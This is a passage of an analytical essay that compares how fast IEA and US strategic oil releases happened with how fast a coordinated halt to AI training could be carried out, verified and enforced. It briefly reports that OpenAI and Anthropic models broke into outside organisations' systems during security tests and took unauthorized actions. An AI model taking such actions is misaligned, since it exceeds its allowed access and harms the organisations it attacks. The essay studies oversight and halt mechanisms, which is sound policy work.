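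Such cases can be sorted by what would shorten the wait. The delay is legal if a signature would shorten it, even if it looks physical at the dock, and physical if shortening it would take another pump or pipeline.

American governments have handled waivers in different ways. In 2005 the waiver was already in force when the IEA acted, and in 2011 some companies had to apply for their own. In 2026 borrowers could use a limited waiver from the President. The U.S. Department of Energy claimed that it was "helping accelerate critical near-term oil flows", but didn't say how many cargoes or days were involved.

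The dates show little sign that Jones Act waivers affected the first delivery. It came twelve days after the winning bidders were announced in 2005, with a general waiver, and five days after the contracts in 2011, without a general waiver. In spring 2026, deliveries stayed below the planned rate despite a waiver. A waiver matters only for oil shipped by sea between American ports, and the first barrels of a release can instead go by pipeline or be exported, which the law doesn't restrict. Waivers probably help more with completing a release, especially when most of the oil leaves by sea, as in 2011.

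Gas in crude oil causes a delay that is partly legal and partly physical. The rules bar the Department from delivering crude above a set pressure. In 2023 its specialists found that seven of the reserve's eight streams of crude could not reach their required rates, either because of this problem or because the caverns were too empty. The Department has asked whether it could relax the limit, since refineries have become better at handling such oil. That would let it deliver more crude in summer, but the gas would still be toxic and flammable, so most of this delay is physical.

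Drawing down the reserve can also create a legal obstacle. American law lets the President order a limited drawdown for a shortage that has not yet become severe, but GAO notes that no such order may take the reserve below 252 mb. On the October estimate, the reserve would hold about 243 mb once the 2026 deliveries were complete, and by 2 December it was near its lowest level since 1982 (Egan, 2026, *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982*). Below the limit, a President would need to find a severe supply interruption or have an obligation to the IEA. Another collective action could still go ahead, because the IEA decision would provide the legal basis, but a purely national release after a hurricane might have to be a loan.

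### Slow by choice

A sceptic could object that none of these dates show how fast governments can act, because governments often chose to go slowly. The IEA invited them to do so in 2026 by letting each member set its own timeframe. On this view, the elapsed times reflect policy choices, and governments could act much faster.

For completion times, the objection is largely right. In 2022 President Biden ordered the release of about 1 mb/d for six months, so 180 mb would have taken about half a year to deliver however well the equipment worked. The last sale that autumn is a clear example of a chosen delay. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Another SPR crude oil sale announced, revised purchase policy unveiled* (2022), the government announced the sale on 18 October with a tender shortened to seven days, but planned to deliver the oil in December, more than a month after bids were due.

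The European record for 2026 supports the same conclusion, since Spain's planned acceleration in October had no known legal or physical cause. Members also still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public emergency stocks on 7 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). When the Governing Board asked members to speed up a week later, they had already prepared plans to do so, which they could not have done if they had been working as fast as they could.

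The objection applies less to first deliveries. Adding up the fastest known time for each stage of an American release gives an estimated minimum of six days. The President's order takes no time, and the notice can follow the same day, as it did in 2011. Companies had three days to bid in 2005. In 2026 the Department chose the winners in three days, and the oil moved that same afternoon or evening. After Hurricane Katrina, the first refinery to ask for a loan got its oil in about four days, without a tender.

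The American sales of 2005 and 2011 therefore took about four times as long as necessary, and the sale of April 2022 about seven times. The 2026 loans took nine days, three more than the six-day estimate. But that estimate is optimistic, because it combines the fastest stages of different releases and because rushing has drawbacks. The three-day tender of 2005 drew only seven bidders, and the four-day tender of 2026 placed barely half the oil.

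Some slow schedules also have a physical cause. In July 2026 the Department was releasing oil more slowly to reduce wear on the reserve, according to Business Report's *America's oil backstop is showing its age*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. An official chose that pace because of the state of the pipes, so calling the delay voluntary would be misleading.

The 2022 release ran at little more than a fifth of the design rate, but GAO reports that it still required repeated emergency repairs to leaking pumps and pipes, overtime for staff, and negotiations with commercial terminals to make room for the oil. GAO concludes that the Department successfully met the President's directive, which is generous given that the last oil left two months after the planned date.

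The reserve may therefore be unable to sustain 2.2 mb/d for long, and pumping 172 mb may take longer than the 78 days that rate implies. The Department has never formally reviewed what the 2022 release revealed about its equipment, so the shortest possible time for a large American release is uncertain. It is probably between three months, based on the pumping rates, and the four months that Energy Secretary Wright promised in March.

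## What the record implies for the speed of a coordinated AI halt

An AI halt would not need the tenders, tankers and pipelines that took up most of the time before the first American oil deliveries. In 2026 one AI company began stopping test runs on the day it noticed a problem, and another switched off two models within hours of a government order. But the US President could order oil releases without delay because Congress had written the power into law long before. No such law for stopping AI training existed when companies paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. Governments in a halt would also have to check that their rivals had stopped, which an oil release does not require.

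### From a joint decision to a verified stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, has published a detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The plan is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, and its precedents come mainly from arms control. The institute's earlier paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), lists the technical measures a halt would need. Neither paper cites the IEA.

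The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many, so in 2025 the ban would have stopped all frontier training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

A halt starts with an international decision. Under the draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. The head of a separate technical body can tighten the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. These emergency limits lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them, and either government can veto them. The IEA's 1974 treaty also lets officials start the process, but stopping the measures takes at least 23 of 30 countries.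 The draft's automatic start is much weaker because either government can cancel it alone.

Each government then has to bind its own companies. Arms control treaties have been slow at this stage. After nine years of intermittent talks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which cut their nuclear arsenals, in 1991. It entered into force in 1994. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and Congress passed the act that applied it to American companies in 1998. Neither treaty was treated as an emergency measure, so a halt could move faster. But the deadlines in the draft AI treaty start only when it enters into force, so they don't cover this stage.

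The third step is notifying developers and data centres. A government can notify a few large developers in an afternoon, but the draft covers anyone who owns a connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities and small companies can afford. A government would first have to find all these owners by going through sales records and requiring owners to report.

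Developers can stop a training run mostly through software. They save copies of the model throughout training in case the hardware fails, so a sudden stop loses only the work done since the last copy. Barnett and colleagues call shutting down AI systems confined to data centres "relatively technically straightforward". A system that had spread to personal computers would be much harder to stop, and they doubt it could be stopped at all.

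The saved copies let a developer resume training just as easily. Unlike an oil delivery, which is complete once the barrel reaches a refinery, a halt has to hold every day, so the last step, verification, is the most demanding. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate large data centres in days or weeks. Sites with over 100,000 H100s or their equivalent are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000. Success is uncertain for sites with 1,000 chips, and the search may become quite difficult below 100.

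The draft gives governments 120 days to register all groups of more than 16 chips and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their present owners, but smaller groups of chips might have to move. The commentary suggests a staged version, with ten days for sites above 100,000 chips and another thirty for those above 10,000.

Barnett and colleagues graded how ready the technology was for each measure in 2025:

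| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and sellers | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Restricting work at the level of a whole data centre | High |
| Moving chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| Deciding which data centres need monitoring | Medium |
| Monitoring work through hardware built into chips | Low |
| Monitoring work through software | Low |

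The measures in the top rows are enough to switch a data centre off and check that it stays off. The low grades matter if governments want to stop training but let companies keep serving customers with existing models, because inspectors must then tell training from serving. A complete shutdown would be easier to verify, but companies would lose their current revenue as well as their next models.

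### What companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. These pauses are the closest we have to dated evidence of how fast a developer can stop.

OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by 11 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert reached its staff on 19 July, at least eight days after the break-in, and they began stopping the test runs the same day. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July.

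The pause in training came next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for deployment. RL is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company also paused the use of its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools, and held back its largest planned RL run. Fortune (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

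OpenAI announced all this on 18 August, thirty days after the alert, when the two-week pause was already over. It restarted the large run on 28 August, day 40, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Neither post gives the day the pause began. The first post calls the large run "planned" and the second says OpenAI "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the company interrupted the run or only postponed it, which would have been easier.

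OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down Astra, its unreleased model. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, and much of the work on Astra was still paused on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company told the US government about the delay voluntarily. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had also withdrawn a different model from its own staff after failures that its earlier tests had missed.

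Anthropic disclosed its incidents in late July and its pauses on 31 August. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and for several weeks stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes this more broadly as a pause in training unreleased models. Axios' narrower description is probably right, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that most RL had resumed while some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them.

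Outsiders can find it hard to tell even whether a pause has ended. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was lifting its pause on outside tests, while Gizmodo, covering the same blog post, wrote that the post gave no end date for the pause.

| What stopped | Trigger | Stop | Company made the stop public | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity test runs | Alert, 19 July | From 19 July | By 26 August | ? |
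| OpenAI, RL on models for deployment | Hugging Face incident | ? | 18 August | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | Hugging Face incident | ? | 18 August | 28 August |
| Anthropic, higher-risk RL environments | Incidents disclosed in July | ? | 31 August | Mostly by 31 August |

Both companies chose what to stop and kept other training going. These dates therefore show that a developer can halt specific work soon after its managers decide to, but not how long a complete stop would take. OpenAI has since written a rule for such cases. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

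The delay in disclosure is a bigger problem for a halt. A foreign government that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have learned of the two-week pause only after it ended, too late to match it or check it.

### Which governments can order a stop

The nearest US precedent is an order restricting access to models. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government letter telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter and that at least one of the models was unavailable within hours.

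The company therefore complied very quickly. The length of the government's own procedure is unknown, because 5:21 pm is only when it ended. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China, but it had never sent one this broad.

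An export law is poorly suited to halting training. It controls which foreigners may receive a technology, and a model that American staff train in an American data centre has not gone to anyone abroad. The department could disrupt a training run by barring a developer's foreign employees from working on it, as it did for two finished models in its June letter. If it used the same law to ban training outright, a company would have good grounds to challenge the order in court.

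A bill in Congress would create a more direct power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, as described in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down or shut them off, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order either. In an article about the bill, Lieu argued that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". The IEA treaty requires members to obtain their powers in advance for the same reason. Congress had not passed the bill by 6 August, when Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quoted him urging it to do so.

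Even if it became law, the bill would be poorly suited to a training halt. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says it is aimed at deployed models that cause catastrophic harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* says the triggers include a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. If a treaty stopped training before anything had gone wrong, these conditions would not be met.

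The penalty may also be too small for the largest developers. The maximum is $20 million a day, and the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a qualifying model. For a company just above that line, the maximum fine would be almost fifteen times its average daily revenue from the model. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, nearly seven times the fine.

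Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The article is mainly about models on the European market. It does not mention stopping a training run, and it sets no deadline for the Commission like the 15 days in the IEA treaty. China's powers matter at least as much as Europe's for a halt, and outsiders would find it harder to establish when China used them.

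### Which oil delays would carry over

A government doesn't need to find a buyer or ship anything to stop a training run, so it would avoid most of the commercial and physical delays of an oil release. It would still have to go through the legal stage.

The short legal delays in oil releases come from countries that already had the power to act. No dated release shows how long a government takes when it has to pass a law first. The oil record therefore supports only the claim that an order under existing law usually takes less than a week. For a state that would need a new law to order an AI halt, treaties like the Chemical Weapons Convention are a better guide than the IEA, and they suggest a delay of a year or more unless an emergency speeds up the legislature.

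A halt could also face some commercial delay over compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take control of privately owned chips by eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use in return for payment. The government and the owners could settle the price after the halt began, but a company might ask a court to suspend the order until they did.

A larger difference is that companies have less incentive to take part in an AI halt. Buyers want the oil in an emergency release and pay for it, but nobody pays a developer to stop training. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

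The best comparison in the oil record is with the European companies that had little reason to sell in 2011. Their governments reduced the stocks they were required to hold but let them choose whether to sell the freed oil, and they probably kept most of it. An AI halt would have to be an order, and governments would have to enforce it against companies that would rather carry on.

Developers do have some reasons to accept a joint halt. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could do harm if others carried on. That objection doesn't apply if everyone stops, and Anthropic has since said that it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". A company that is behind its rivals might also gain from a halt. Both motives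 are weak until verification works, because they depend on confidence that the others have stopped.

Governments and companies also have far less practice at halting AI. The IEA's members had stocks, sales rules and storage sites before each release, and in 1991 they had prepared for five months. The company pauses of 2026 gave two developers some experience of stopping parts of their work. But the pauses didn't test a government order, let alone one that several governments gave on the same day.

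### Adding up or waiting for the last

A barrel from Japan eases an oil shortage whether or not Spain has released any, so a release that reaches 80 percent of its target brings much of the benefit. An AI halt may bring far less of its intended benefit if one major participant doesn't stop.

Suppose five invented countries agree to stop all large training runs. The table gives each country's share of the world's large-scale training and how many days it needs to stop.

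| Country | Share of training | Day its last large run stops |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 3 |
| Q | 35% | 60 |
| R | 12% | 5 |
| S | 8% | 9 |
| T | 5% | 90 |

The median stopping time is nine days. If the same countries had pledged 100 mb of oil in these proportions and delivered it on these days, 60 mb would have reached the market by day 9 and 95 mb by day 60. Few people would call that release a failure, but in the halt, Q's developers are still training on day 59 with more than a third of the world's original capacity. If the aim is to stop everyone from training a more powerful model, the halt takes effect on day 60, nearly seven times the median.

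T stops even later, but this matters less if its 5 percent is too small to train a frontier model. The relevant date is when the last participant able to train one stops. T could become important if chips or researchers moved there while the others were shutting down.

This result also depends on who is ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. If P leads and Q is six months behind, the world's most advanced model stops improving on day 3, and on day 60 Q is still about four months short of where P stopped. If Q leads, progress continues for the full 60 days. The claim that a halt is only as fast as its slowest major participant is therefore too strong when that participant is well behind.

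Over the first 60 days of the partial halt, the five countries together do about 44 percent of the training they would otherwise have done. If the danger grows with the total amount of training and experiment, cutting that amount by more than half is a real gain. If the danger comes from the first model to pass some threshold, the reduction helps only if it slows the developer closest to that threshold.

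P may not see it that way, however. Its lead over Q has shrunk by two months, and it may restart its own runs to protect the rest of that lead. If inspectors need another two weeks to confirm that Q has stopped, P will have waited 71 days before it knows that the others kept the agreement. Governments that foresee this may refuse to stop first, whereas an IEA member that releases its oil early does not risk losing a lead in this way.

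Adding participants makes a prompt halt less likely. If each of five countries has an 80 percent chance of stopping within ten days, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all five do so is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. With two countries it is 64 percent. By contrast, in an oil release with equal shares, the expected delivery by day 10 would be 80 percent of the total in both cases. This favours starting a halt with the few states able to train frontier models and bringing in the others afterwards, as Scher and colleagues propose.

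### Whether a halt would be faster than an oil release

With the right law in place, the first AI developer would almost certainly halt sooner than the first oil arrives after an IEA decision. The American loans of 2026 took nine days to deliver any oil, while Anthropic complied with the June order in hours. Frontier training also takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and so few developers run them that a government could telephone them all in a day.

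A halt could also finish sooner than an oil release, because stopping training runs isn't limited by anything like a pipeline's daily capacity. If every major state ordered its developers to stop at midnight, most large runs could be over by the following day.

The reasons to expect a slower halt concern what happens before the order and after training stops. As of August 2026, the United States had no law written for ordering a halt to training, and the one order it had given to a developer relied on an unpublished reading of an export law. States would also have to agree on what to stop. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused "training", each paused only particular kinds of reinforcement learning and let other work continue. The draft treaty needs separate limits for a model's initial training and for later changes to it, because a developer could otherwise keep improving an old model.

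Verification would probably take longest. Even the optimistic estimate for finding large data centres is days or weeks, and the 120 days for registering all the smaller groups of chips is an untested guess. The US Department of Energy far overran a 120-day estimate in 2026, despite decades of experience with its own caverns. Officials searching for chips that owners might be hiding would have less control over the outcome than the department had.

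Scher and colleagues hope that chips will one day report their own use, which would make much of the searching and moving unnecessary. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a mechanism secure enough to resist a state's covert attempts to defeat it. Governments would then have to replace or refit the chips already in use. A halt in the near future would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use.

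A slow start would also make the halt harder to enforce. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If research continued at that rate and states took a year to set up inspections, they would have to look for groups of chips a third the size of those that mattered at signing. For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods. That restriction would have to reach thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, and inspectors can't confirm that the research has stopped by measuring electricity use.
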